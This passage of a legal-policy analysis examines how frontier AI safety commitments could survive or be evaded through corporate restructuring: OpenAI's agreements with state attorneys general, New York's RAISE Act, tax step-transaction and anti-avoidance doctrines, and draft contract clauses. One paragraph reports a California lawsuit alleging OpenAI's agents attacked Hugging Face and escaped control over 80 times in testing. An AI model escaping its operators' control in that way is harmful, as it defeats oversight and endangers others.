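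The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a material reduction in the Class N rights. A notice that omits material facts does not count as filed. The Attorney General can hire experts to review the transaction at the nonprofit's expense, but no clause lets him approve or reject it. If he objects, he has to persuade a court, for example by arguing that the nonprofit's directors are breaching their duty to the charity. Three weeks gives him time to prepare little more than an urgent application.

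The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, but it has no successors-and-assigns clause. If the nonprofit merged into another organisation, Delaware's merger law would probably transfer the nonprofit's duties to that organisation. But a company that bought the PBC's models would have no obligations to California under the memorandum.

The table shows how the memorandum would apply if the PBC made the first five of A's six moves while the nonprofit held its Class N stock. The sixth, a bankruptcy auction, would also depend on bankruptcy law.

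| Move by the PBC | Nonprofit's approval | Notice to California | Safety committee's authority afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reverse triangular merger | Almost certainly needed | 21 days | Depends on its contract with the PBC |
| 2. Sale of weights and code | Needed if the assets are material | Not expressly required | None over the buyer |
| 3. 49% of a joint venture | Needed only if material assets are sold to it | Not expressly required | Only if the venture is a "controlled affiliate" |
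| 4. Licence and hiring | Probably not needed | Not expressly required | None over the rival |
| 5. Separation and later merger | Probably needed for the separation, but not for the merger | Not expressly required | Ends for the subsidiary once OpenAI loses control of it |

The most surprising gap is that Move 2 requires no notice, since selling the PBC's main models would matter as much as selling the PBC itself. The Attorney General might hear of a sale at one of his office's quarterly meetings with the PBC's senior staff, but the PBC could agree to and complete a sale between meetings. A better clause would require notice of any transfer of model weights or Class N stock, make the recipient sign the memorandum, and bar the nonprofit from consenting until the Attorney General had confirmed he did not object.

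### Delaware's conditions

Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection with much the same conditions as California's memorandum. State law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis, to analyse the plan. Not For Private Gain compared the two documents point by point and found that both require 21 days' notice of a change of control, while only California's requires notice if OpenAI moves its headquarters out of the state. Delaware's announcement, like California's memorandum, gives the Attorney General advance notice but no veto.

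Involving two attorneys general provides some insurance, because either can act if the other is unwilling. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that they could in principle intervene if the safety committee, for commercial reasons, failed to stop a dangerous release. It also points to a weakness in the nonprofit's control, which is that other shareholders can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit chooses the replacements, but a director who puts safety ahead of profit could still lose their seat.

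### The first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance on 20 points. It found OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially noncompliant, including the duties to consider only the mission in safety decisions and to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources. The group found no public evidence that the safety committee had any dedicated staff.

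The memorandum gave the nonprofit a year to have two directors who do not sit on the PBC's board, the committee's chair and one other. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano became the second on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Both assessments come from critics of the restructuring who relied on public information, and much of what they wanted to check is confidential.

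OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. A public offering would not by itself end the nonprofit's powers, because the PBC would remain the same legal person and the nonprofit could keep its Class N stock. The safety committee's right to approve the PBC's decisions is less certain to survive, because it comes from an unpublished contract that could contain an end date or an exception for a listing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights will survive. The Attorney General should already know whether they will, since OpenAI had to send him the contract.

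California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its models' attack on Hugging Face, Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the PBC, and relies on the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which apply even to companies that have signed no agreement with the state. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If so, the memorandum's regular meetings and promises of timely information have not given the state the facts it wanted.

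### New York's disclosure statement

The disclosure statement in New York's amended RAISE Act looks more like a licence, because a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the developer to renew the statement every two years, after any material change to the reported information, and when ownership of the model is transferred.

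The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the last trigger as "a change in ownership", but the statute refers to ownership of the model, not the company. In Move 1, A still owns its model, so this trigger does not apply. A must renew anyway if it is privately held, because its list of owners has changed. In Move 2, ownership of the model passes, but the statute does not specify whether the seller or the buyer must renew.

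A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer lists only owners of 50% or more. An investor with 30% of a publicly traded developer would therefore not appear, even if it controlled the company.

The statement also differs from a licence because the state has no stated grounds for rejecting a new owner. A developer complies with the section by filing accurate information and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, has already opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) probably lets the office make a rule requiring earlier notice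 of a sale, but not one requiring the office's consent.

### The case for and against a frontier AI licence

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a general licence to train or release a frontier model, so regulators have no licence through which to require their consent to a transfer. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that he favoured an agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence. Congress did not create one, and California and New York instead adopted laws based on disclosure and developers' own frameworks.

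The main argument for a licence is that it would cover restructurings that successor clauses miss. The buyer in Move 2 and the joint venture in Move 3 would each need their own licence, whatever they had agreed with A. So would the rival in Move 4 if it trained a new model with A's former researchers. The regulator could set the same minimum duties for all of them without having to decide who counted as A's successor. It could also demand confidential documents that A's outside body would never see.

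One objection is that the regulator would not know what to require. The NRC can check a plant against detailed engineering standards, while developers still disagree about which tests show that a frontier model is safe. Large companies can also afford a long application more easily than new ones, so a licence could protect the leading developers from competition. The second Palisades review took 19 months, and a model could be obsolete by then. The Paramount case shows that officials can use a broad consent power to obtain promises unrelated to the purpose of the licence.

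A developer can also copy its weights abroad, which is impossible with a reactor, and can do so in much less time than a review would take. A licence would so need to ban unapproved transfers of weights, and even that ban would not reach a foreign company that already had a copy. A state that tried to create its own licence could face a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the firm considers even New York's disclosure law a possible target.

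A narrower rule based on bank law would avoid some of these problems. New York's legislature could require 60 days' notice before anyone acquires a registered developer or the weights of its frontier models. The office could object only if the buyer refused to adopt the developer's existing safety framework or lacked the staff and money to follow it. If the office did nothing, the deal could go ahead. This would bind the buyers in Moves 1 and 2 without requiring every developer to get permission to train a model, and limiting the grounds for objection would give the office less room to make unrelated demands. The buyer could still weaken the framework later unless the law also required the office to approve changes for a fixed period after the sale.

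## Treating a series of corporate steps as one transaction

Most transfer clauses apply to each event separately, so a company may be able to avoid them by splitting a prohibited transfer into several steps. Suppose A's contract bars it from transferring model weights to outsiders but, as is common, lets it move assets to a wholly owned subsidiary. Each step of Move 5 then seems to comply. The contract allows the transfer to the subsidiary, giving the subsidiary's shares to investors transfers no weights, and A is not a party to the later merger. An outsider ends up with the weights, although A arguably never broke its contract. American tax courts have dealt with plans like this since the 1930s.

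### *Gregory v. Helvering*

A court that puts substance over form applies the law to what the parties actually did, whatever they called it. The best-known example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in a company called Monitor. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money, but if United had simply handed them to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. She took a longer route:

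1. On 18 September 1928, she set up a new company, Averill.
2. Three days later, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to her.
3. On 24 September, she dissolved Averill and received the Monitor shares.
4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

The tax code let shareholders receive shares tax-free in a "reorganization", a term that included a transfer of assets to a company the same shareholders controlled. Gregory therefore reported only a capital gain of $76,007.88, on which she owed about $9,500 at the 12.5% rate then available for such gains. If she had received a dividend, the whole sale price would have been subject to surtax at rates of up to 20%, and she would have owed at most about $26,700. The plan saved her no more than about $17,000.

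The Court accepted that Gregory's steps matched the wording of the statute and that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. She lost because the statute was about reorganising a business, and Averill, the company she set up, never had one. It existed for six days, and its only purpose was to pass on the shares. The Court called the plan "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance".

Later courts developed this reasoning into the business-purpose doctrine, which requires a transaction to serve some purpose other than saving tax. A similar rule for safety commitments would rarely catch Move 5, because a subsidiary that trains models has a real business and A can truthfully say that investors wanted to finance it separately. The dispute would be about whether to treat the separation and the merger as one transaction.

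### Three tests for joining steps

Under the step-transaction doctrine, a court treats several formally separate steps as one transaction. *Bank of New York Mellon Trust Company, N.A. v. Liberty Media Corporation* (Holland, 2011), a Delaware Supreme Court opinion, describes three tests for when to do so.

The binding-commitment test is the strictest. A court joins the steps only if someone was legally bound to take the later steps when the first was taken. The leading case is *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). Pacific Telephone moved part of its business into a new company, then offered its shareholders about 57% of the new company's shares in 1961 and the rest in 1963. The shareholders wanted the two offers to count as one, which would have spared them tax. The U.S. Supreme Court refused because Pacific had not bound itself in 1961 to make the second offer.

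Under the end-result test, a court asks whether the parties planned the steps from the start as parts of a single deal. In *King Enterprises v. United States* (1969), Minute Maid bought Tenco's shares and merged Tenco into itself a few months later. No contract with the sellers required the merger, but the Court of Claims treated the purchase and the merger as one reorganisation because the merger was the intended result.

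Under the mutual-interdependence test, a court treats the steps as one transaction if the first would have been "fruitless" without the others. In *American Bantam Car v. Commissioner* (1948), investors transferred a failed carmaker's assets to a new company in return for its common shares. They later gave some of those shares to the underwriters who were selling the company's preferred stock. The Tax Court kept the steps separate because the new company could have made cars even if the underwriters had sold nothing.

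### *Court Holding* and *Cumberland*

Small differences in the facts can change the result. In *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.* (1945), a company negotiated the sale of its apartment building and then learned how much tax it would owe. It gave the building to its two shareholders as a dividend, and they sold it to the same buyer on nearly the same terms. The Supreme Court disregarded the dividend and taxed the company as the seller.

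In *United States v. Cumberland Public Service Co.* (1950), the shareholders of a small Kentucky electricity company offered their shares to a local co-operative, which wanted only the equipment. The company refused to sell the equipment because of the tax, so the shareholders took the equipment out of the company and sold it to the co-operative themselves. This time the Supreme Court accepted that the shareholders were the sellers.

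In both cases the buyer got the property, the shareholders got the money and the company hoped to avoid tax. The main difference was that Court Holding had negotiated the sale itself before changing course, while Cumberland's shareholders had negotiated theirs. A well-advised company can arrange for someone else to negotiate. In Move 5, A could leave the merger negotiations to the subsidiary's new owners, so that its own files contain no record of them.

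### The economic substance rule

In 2010 Congress wrote a related doctrine into section 7701(o) of the tax code. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it passes a two-part test:

- it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax; and
- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from that tax.

The section defines "transaction" to include a series of transactions.

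A taxpayer who fails the test owes the unpaid tax plus a penalty. Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Imposition of accuracy-related penalty on underpayments*, the penalty is 20% of the underpayment, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the relevant facts. On a $10 million underpayment, inadequate disclosure therefore adds $2 million. Liability for the penalty is strict, so good faith is no defence, and the taxpayer must make the disclosure when filing the return, according to the National Law Review's *Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination* (2025).

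Courts disagree about when the doctrine is relevant. In *Patel v. Commr* (November 2025), the U.S. Tax Court considered a doctor whose businesses paid just over $4.5 million in premiums to small insurance companies he had founded. Much of the premium money flowed back to his own insurers. Ordinary commercial cover in the same years cost the businesses about $68,000 to $106,000 a year. The arrangement failed both parts of the test, but the court held that judges must first decide separately whether the doctrine is relevant, by looking at how courts used it before 2010. The Tax Court followed this approach in a later case, *Kadau II*, according to the blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026).

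In April 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a broader view in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026). A telecoms company had carried out a four-step plan over four days in December 2018. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of artificial earnings in a Belgian subsidiary. The fourth was the sale of that subsidiary within the group, on which the company claimed a $2.4 billion deduction. The company conceded that the first three steps had no economic substance, but argued that the economic substance doctrine did not apply because the plan complied with the tax code and used ordinary business steps. The majority judged all four steps together and held that the doctrine is relevant whenever a taxpayer uses the code mechanically "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress".

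Judge Eid dissented and would have examined each step separately, applying the doctrine only where the text of the code concerns economic reality or the taxpayer's motive, as Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* explains. On 17 August 2026, the full Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case, with three of its 12 judges dissenting (*Liberty Global v. United States*). Eid objected that the majority's test leaves too much to courts and the government. Steptoe reports that *Patel* is going to another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, which could adopt the Tax Court's narrower approach.

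Section 7701(o) concerns tax benefits, so A's outside body could not use it. But a contract can copy its definition of a transaction, and its higher penalty for concealment gives companies a reason to reveal their plans.

### Delaware and the Liberty Media spin-offs

Delaware courts usually judge a corporate transaction by its legal form. Under the doctrine of independent legal significance, a transaction that follows one part of the corporation statute is governed by that part, even if another route to the same result would have given shareholders more protection. In *Hariton v. Arco Electronics* (1963), Arco sold all its assets for shares in the buyer and planned to dissolve and distribute those shares to its shareholders. A merger would have had the same effect but would have let dissenting shareholders demand the cash value of their shares. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the sale because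 Arco had followed the rules for asset sales.

Delaware judges sometimes look at the whole plan. Holland cited *Twin Bridges v. Draper* (2007), in which the Court of Chancery treated a change to a partnership agreement and the merger that followed as one transaction. A's outside body could not be sure which approach a judge would take.

Liberty Media, an American media group, had about $4.2 billion of bonds outstanding in 2010. Its bond contract contained the usual successor-obligor covenant on disposals of substantially all its assets. Liberty had already separated three businesses and given their shares to its shareholders, and it was planning a fourth separation.

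| Business separated | Year | Book value | Share of Liberty's assets in March 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International cable | 2004 | $11.79 billion | 19% |
| Discovery, a television channel | 2005 | $5.825 billion | 10% |
| Stake in DirecTV and other entertainment businesses | 2009 | $14.2 billion | 23% |
| Starz, the Atlanta Braves and others | Announced in 2010 | $9.1 billion | 15% |
| Total | | $40.9 billion | 67% |

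The fourth deal was clearly too small to break the covenant on its own. A bondholder argued that all four deals belonged to a "disaggregation strategy" that was moving Liberty's assets beyond its lenders' reach. There was some evidence for this, as Liberty's chairman, John Malone, had called the first separation "the first shoe to drop" and a model to follow. The covenant also referred to a "series of transactions".

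The Delaware Supreme Court, applying New York law, ruled for Liberty. Holland relied on *Sharon Steel*, in which the seller had adopted a formal plan to liquidate before it sold anything. Liberty had no such plan. It separated the cable business because expansion abroad would have needed heavy borrowing, Discovery because its partners would not let it take control, and DirecTV because it could not finance a full purchase during the financial crisis. It also bought businesses throughout the period. The trial judge had found that separate decisions made over seven years were not a single transaction just because they followed a consistent strategy.

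The words "series of transactions" did not help the bondholders. Holland treated them as standard wording that only confirmed the rule in *Sharon Steel*. He noted that bond lawyers had published a stricter model clause in 1965, which would have counted each disposal "together with all prior" ones. The trial judge had also applied the three step-transaction tests and found that none was met, but the Supreme Court did not decide whether New York would adopt them. Neither court decided whether 67% would have been "substantially all".

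Given this decision, A's outside body may gain very little from a contract that only mentions a "series of transactions", and even public statements of a general strategy may not prove a plan.

### Move 5 under the three tests

Whether Move 5 counts as one transaction depends on what A knew and intended when it separated the subsidiary.

| Facts at the time of the separation | Binding commitment | End result | Mutual interdependence |
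|---|---|---|---|
| A has signed an agreement that requires the separation and then the merger | Yes | Yes | Normally yes |
| A has agreed the merger terms informally, but the subsidiary could survive alone | No | Yes | No |
| A has no merger partner in mind, but the subsidiary has no computers and cannot operate without one | No | Arguable | Yes |
| The subsidiary can survive alone, and the partner first appears six months later | No | No | No |

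The second row probably describes the most realistic deliberate plan. Experienced lawyers would avoid a binding agreement, and a subsidiary with its own staff and computers has an obvious independent use. Only the end-result test covers that plan, and it requires evidence of intention from A's internal documents. The outside body would have to obtain those documents in a lawsuit, possibly after the merger had closed.

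### A draft aggregation clause

An aggregation clause sets out when several steps count as one transaction. Under the draft below, steps count as one if they meet any of the three tests, and A bears the burden of proof when the steps are close together. The Work, as defined earlier, consists of A's weights, code, training data and Core Team.

> 1. A Step is any transfer, licence, merger, share sale, share distribution or hiring arrangement that involves part of the Work or a company that holds part of it. Ordinary customer licences are not Steps.
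> 2. Steps form one transaction if, at the time of the first Step:
>    (a) anyone was legally bound to take the later Step;
>    (b) A planned the later Step or was discussing it with another company; or
>    (c) the first Step made little commercial sense without the later one.
> 3. If Steps form one transaction, this contract applies as if A had transferred everything directly to the company that ends up with it. An exception for one Step does not cover the whole transaction.
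> 4. The parties will presume that Steps form one transaction if they occur within 24 months of each other and leave part of the Work with the same company or its affiliates. A can rebut this only by showing, from records made at the time, that none of the conditions in Clause 2 applies. For Steps further apart, the Evaluator must prove that at least one of those conditions applies.
> 5. A will give the Evaluator 30 days' notice of each Step and of any later Step that it is planning or discussing. If A leaves out a later Step, it cannot rebut the presumption for that Step.
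> 6. A will not give up control of a company that holds part of the Work until that company has signed this contract, including this clause.

In Move 5, the steps are nine months apart and leave the weights with the merged company, so the presumption applies. If A planned the merger, then before giving away the subsidiary's shares it had to get the third company to promise to test the models. If A can prove that the third company appeared later, it did not break the contract by failing to get that promise.

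Clause 6 covers this second possibility. By the time of the merger, A no longer controls what the subsidiary signs, so the subsidiary has to accept the contract while A still owns it. The subsidiary then owes A's duties itself, including the duty not to sign a merger agreement until the merged company has promised to test the models. If A does not arrange this and the Evaluator finds out only after the merger, the Evaluator can sue A but has no contract with the company that holds the weights. The Evaluator should therefore use the notice period to ask a court to stop the share distribution.

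The clause also covers transfers made in stages. Under the earlier definition, a rival continues the Work if it obtains both A's code and A's training data. A might license the code to a rival in March and the data to the rival's sister company in November. Because the clause treats the two licences as one transaction, they would meet the definition, and A would need the rival's promise before granting the second.

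### Choosing the look-back period

The 24-month period is a compromise. It comfortably covers Move 5, but a company can avoid it by spacing its steps further apart. It would have combined the first two of Liberty Media's separations (29% of the assets) and the last two (38%), but never all of them (67%). A contract that depends on the share of assets sold should therefore count every disposal since it was signed, as the 1965 model clause did. This matters less for A, because its earlier draft protects each model separately, however small its share of the business.

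A longer presumption would also burden a larger number of honest deals. For example, A might separate a subsidiary for good reasons but have too few records from that time to rebut the presumption.

Records can also mislead. In *Patel*, the U.S. Tax Court found that the doctor's advisers had written a business plan for his first insurance company after he had decided to create it. An arbitrator should therefore give more weight to emails, draft agreements and payments to advisers than to a formal memo about the purpose of a separation. If A put nothing in writing to avoid leaving such evidence, it would have no records to rebut the presumption.

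## Writing a general anti-avoidance rule for safety commitments

Most draft clauses so far contain a number that a company can stay just below, such as 24 months between steps, 25% of the votes, or half of the Core Team. A general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) has no such number and depends on whether an arrangement defeats a rule's purpose.

Legislatures usually begin with specific rules, each aimed at a known scheme. Advisers then design new schemes around those rules, and some companies use them before the legislature closes the gap. A general rule can apply to a scheme nobody foresaw. It can also give judges a power they have declined to assume. Unlike the American court in *Gregory*, the Supreme Court of Canada refused in *Stubart Investments v. The Queen* (1984) to disregard a transaction just because it had no business purpose. Canada's Parliament responded with a general rule in 1988.

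### Canada's section 245

Section 245 of Canada's Income Tax Act poses three questions:

1. Did the taxpayer get a tax benefit?
2. Did the benefit come from an avoidance transaction? Until 2024, this meant a transaction without a primary purpose other than getting the benefit.
3. Did the transaction abuse the provisions that the taxpayer relied on?

To answer the third question, a court first works out what the provisions are for and then decides whether the transaction defeats that purpose.

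In *Canada Trustco* (2005), a mortgage company bought a fleet of trailers for C$120 million and leased them back to the seller through an intermediary. It took almost no financial risk but deducted about C$31 million in the first year for the trailers' loss of value. The Supreme Court held that the taxpayer must disprove the first two points and the government must prove abuse, with the benefit of any doubt going to the taxpayer. The government lost because the Court found that the law allowed deductions based on what a company had paid, and could not find that it was also meant to limit them to companies that bore a real risk.

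The Court reached the opposite result in *Deans Knight* (2023). A failed drug company had about C$90 million of unused losses and other deductions. The law barred a company from using such losses in a new business after someone acquired control of it, meaning enough votes to elect the board. An investor, Matco, took rights to 79% of the company's equity but only 35% of its votes, and used a contract to restrict what the company could do without Matco's consent. Matco found the company a new business, investing in corporate bonds, whose profits the old losses could shelter from tax. The Court held, seven to one, that Matco had obtained the "functional equivalent" of control and that the plan defeated the purpose of the restriction. The AI equivalent would be a buyer that stops at 24.9% of A's votes and gets the rest of its influence by contract.

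Parliament strengthened section 245 in 2024. A transaction is now an avoidance transaction if the tax benefit was one of its main purposes, which is easier to prove. A significant lack of economic substance tends to indicate abuse. Parliament also added a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit, which a taxpayer can avoid by disclosing the transaction to the authorities.

### The British rule and its panel

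The UK's rule, in the Finance Act 2013, also covers arrangements that have a tax advantage as one of their main purposes. But it applies only if entering into them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. Even if the judge finds a scheme unreasonable, the taxpayer wins if a sensible person could disagree. The judge considers whether the steps were contrived, whether they exploited a shortcoming in the law, and whether the result fits the law's policy.

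The tax authority, HMRC, must consult an advisory panel of outside experts before it can apply the rule. Three members consider each case. Their opinion does not bind anyone, but a court must take it into account. The panel gave its first opinion in July 2017, on a scheme that paid staff in gold bullion, and published more than a dozen over the next few years, nearly all against the taxpayer. HMRC chooses which cases to send and has good reason to start with the most blatant, so this record does not show that the panel favours HMRC.

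There is limited evidence that general anti-avoidance rules change behaviour. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019) found that listed Chinese companies avoided less tax after China adopted a general rule in 2008. China also cut its corporate tax rate that year, which makes the rule's effect hard to isolate. *Tax planning by multinational firms* (Johansson and colleagues, 2017), an OECD paper, found that strong anti-avoidance rules reduced the shifting of profits between countries but raised companies' compliance costs. It measured several kinds of rules together, so it does not isolate the effect of general rules. Neither study concerns safety duties.

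### General rules outside tax

American companies must notify the antitrust authorities before a large acquisition and then wait. Under a regulation (16 CFR 801.90), the authorities disregard any transaction or device that a company uses to avoid this duty and look instead at "the substance of the transaction".

Toshiba, which urgently needed cash, agreed in March 2016 to sell its medical equipment business to Canon for about $6.1 billion. A newly created company took the voting shares for a nominal sum, while Canon paid almost the full price for an option to acquire them, so Toshiba had its money before the antitrust review. The U.S. Justice Department treated the arrangement as a device for avoidance, and in 2019 the two companies paid $2.5 million each to settle. Together, that was less than 0.1% of the price, so the rule against such devices worked but probably did little to deter other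 companies in a hurry to close a deal.

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on the largest online platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 13 prohibits a company from splitting up its services to stay below the Act's size thresholds. It also prohibits gatekeepers from undermining their duties by any behaviour, whether "of a contractual, commercial or technical nature". If a gatekeeper does so, the European Commission can specify what the gatekeeper must do to comply.

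The American regulation depends on the company's purpose, while Article 13's broader ban depends on the effect of its behaviour. A breach is easier to prove under a test based on effect, and such a test suits conduct that a company fully controls, such as the design of its own software. But it would be harsh on A when it reorganises, because its reorganisations often weaken a safety commitment without anyone intending it.

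### California's SB 1047

An AI bill has already contained a limited anti-avoidance rule, in a clause on affiliates. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety protocol. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of their use, but he did not mention the affiliates clause.

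That clause required a court to "disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliated companies jointly liable if it found that they had taken steps, in developing their structure, "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability", and that the structure stood in the way of penalties, damages or an injunction as a result.

Suppose A's parent trains a model in a subsidiary that rents its computers, borrows its staff and has $2 million in the bank. The computing power costs $1 billion. For a first violation that harmed someone or threatened public safety, the maximum penalty under the California Legislature's bill was 10% of that cost, or $100 million. The subsidiary could pay only a fiftieth of that. If the court found both conditions met, the state could collect the full penalty from the parent.

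The word "unreasonably" matters because every subsidiary limits its parent's liability, and companies usually create one with that in mind. A court might reasonably have asked whether the subsidiary had enough money or insurance for the risks it was taking. The second condition would have protected a group whose subsidiary could pay, or whose subsidiary ran out of money for an unrelated reason, such as a failed product. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) listed the two conditions without a causal link when summarizing an earlier draft, but the final bill required one.

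The clause covered liability for violations and did not oblige an affiliate to test anything. It also would not have applied to the unrelated buyer in the asset sale (Move 2). The bill did not define "affiliated entities", so the parties would first have argued about control.

### Ordinary veil-piercing

Without such a clause, a state would have to ask a court to pierce the corporate veil, which means holding owners responsible for their company's debts. California courts require that the company and its owner not really be separate, and that treating them as separate would produce an unfair result. They look for mixed bank accounts, ignored corporate formalities and too little capital. Delaware courts are stricter and generally require that the use of the company itself involve fraud or a similar injustice.

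Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, examined about 1,600 American cases and found that courts pierced the veil in roughly 40% of them, but never to reach the shareholders of a publicly held company. A well-advised AI group would keep separate accounts and hold proper board meetings, which would remove much of the usual evidence for piercing the veil. SB 1047's clause would have helped against such a group because it did not depend on sloppy record-keeping. But it required proof of a deliberate attempt to limit liability, which California's ordinary test does not always require.

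English law has a narrower doctrine that is well suited to broken promises. In *Gilford Motor Co v Horne* (1933), a former managing director had promised not to solicit his old employer's customers, but solicited them through a new company owned by his wife and an employee. The Court of Appeal granted an injunction against both him and the company. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a court may pierce the corporate veil when someone deliberately uses a company they control to evade an existing duty. If A promised to test its models and then trained one in a company it secretly ran, A's outside body could rely on these cases, but not against an independent buyer.

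### What became of the clause

Other states copied SB 1047's clause at first, then dropped it.

| Measure | Date | Affiliate-liability clause |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Yes |
| Massachusetts, original bill | January 2025 | Yes, slightly reworded |
| New York RAISE Act, as introduced | March 2025 | Yes, almost word for word |
| RAISE Act, as passed | June 2025 | No |
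| California SB 53 | September 2025 | No |
| Massachusetts, committee redraft | October 2025 | No |
| RAISE Act, replacement text | Introduced January 2026 | No |
| Minnesota bill | March 2026 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | No |

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate Docket, No. 1909* (2025) and the New York State Senate's first RAISE bill kept both of California's conditions. New York's legislators removed the clause before passing the bill, but the final text kept the separate rule on buyers of a model. A Massachusetts committee dropped the clause when it rewrote the bill along the lines of SB 53, as *Senate No. 2630*.

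SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, uses affiliates only to calculate revenue. The committee's *SB 53* (2025) calls it "much narrower than its predecessor" and lists what legislators cut during negotiations, including independent audits and 90% of the maximum penalty. The list doesn't include affiliate liability, which suggests that legislators did not negotiate over it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that New York aligned its act with California's, after which the narrower law became the model for other states.

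Illinois went further than California by requiring annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* deals with restructuring only through a disclosure statement like New York's. Developers must renew the Illinois statement every year and when a model's ownership changes. The Minnesota Legislature's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* (2026) would let injured people sue, but it has no affiliate clause either.

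The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, takes a different approach when a developer has no assets or can't be reached. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a company that deploys the product may have to replace the developer as defendant. This could help an injured person get paid, but it puts the cost on a customer that had no part in deciding how the developer was structured.

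New York and Illinois may have accidentally kept a weak substitute. Their laws define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", wording that also appeared in SB 1047. In Move 3, the joint venture, a state could argue that A and its partner trained the model together as one person, so they must publish and follow a framework for it. No court has considered this argument, and SB 53 doesn't define "person".

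### A draft rule for Developer A

No state has enacted a general anti-avoidance rule for safety commitments, so A and the Evaluator would have to write their own. The draft uses Canada's three questions, the British reasonableness test and a panel.

> 1. The purpose of this contract is to ensure that nobody releases a frontier model built with a substantial part of the Work until the Evaluator has tested it and had the chance to halt its release.
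> 2. An arrangement in which A takes part is abusive if:
>    (a) it would allow the release of such a model without a test or a power to halt that would have applied if A had built and released the model itself;
>    (b) this was one of A's main purposes; and
>    (c) nobody could reasonably regard the result as consistent with Clause 1.
> 3. The Evaluator must prove (a) and (c). A must disprove (b), using records made at the time.
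> 4. A panel of three decides within 30 days. An arbitration institution appoints a retired judge, a corporate lawyer and a specialist in model testing, none of whom has worked for A or the Evaluator in the past three years. The decision binds both parties, and the panel publishes a summary.
> 5. If an arrangement is abusive:
>    (a) A owes the duties in this contract as if the model were its own;
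>    (b) A will not complete the arrangement or, if it already has, will provide no more staff, code, computing power or money until the company that holds the model signs this contract; and
>    (c) if A did not disclose the arrangement in advance, it will pay the cost of the missing tests into a fund that the Evaluator can use only for testing.
> 6. A may submit a plan to the panel in confidence. If the panel does not object within 20 days, the plan is not abusive, provided A described it fully and follows it. The panel may clear a plan on conditions.
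> 7. Compliance with the other clauses is not a defence.

The benefit in Clause 2(a) is avoiding a test or a halt, so a reorganisation that saves tax but leaves the testing in place is never abusive. This panel makes the final decision, unlike the British one, because a model could be on sale for years before a court ruled. The payment in Clause 5(c) covers the cost of specific tests, which makes it easier to defend in an American court than a round sum. Clause 6 lets A get an answer before it signs a deal. The British rule has no formal clearance procedure, but American companies can ask the FTC's staff informally whether they must report a merger.

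### Two reorganisations under the draft

Suppose A helps to set up a new company, B, to train A's next model. A licenses its training code to B but not its data, and B buys similar data elsewhere. With A's agreement, B hires 45% of the Core Team, including four of the team's ten leaders. A takes 20% of B's votes and an option to buy the other shares in three years. B has not signed any safety commitments and plans to release the model without testing it.

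A has stayed below every threshold in the earlier drafts. B has not continued the Work as defined, because that requires either both the code and the data, half of the team, or most of its leaders. B is also not presumed to be an affiliate. The steps fall short of the thresholds even when treated as one transaction.

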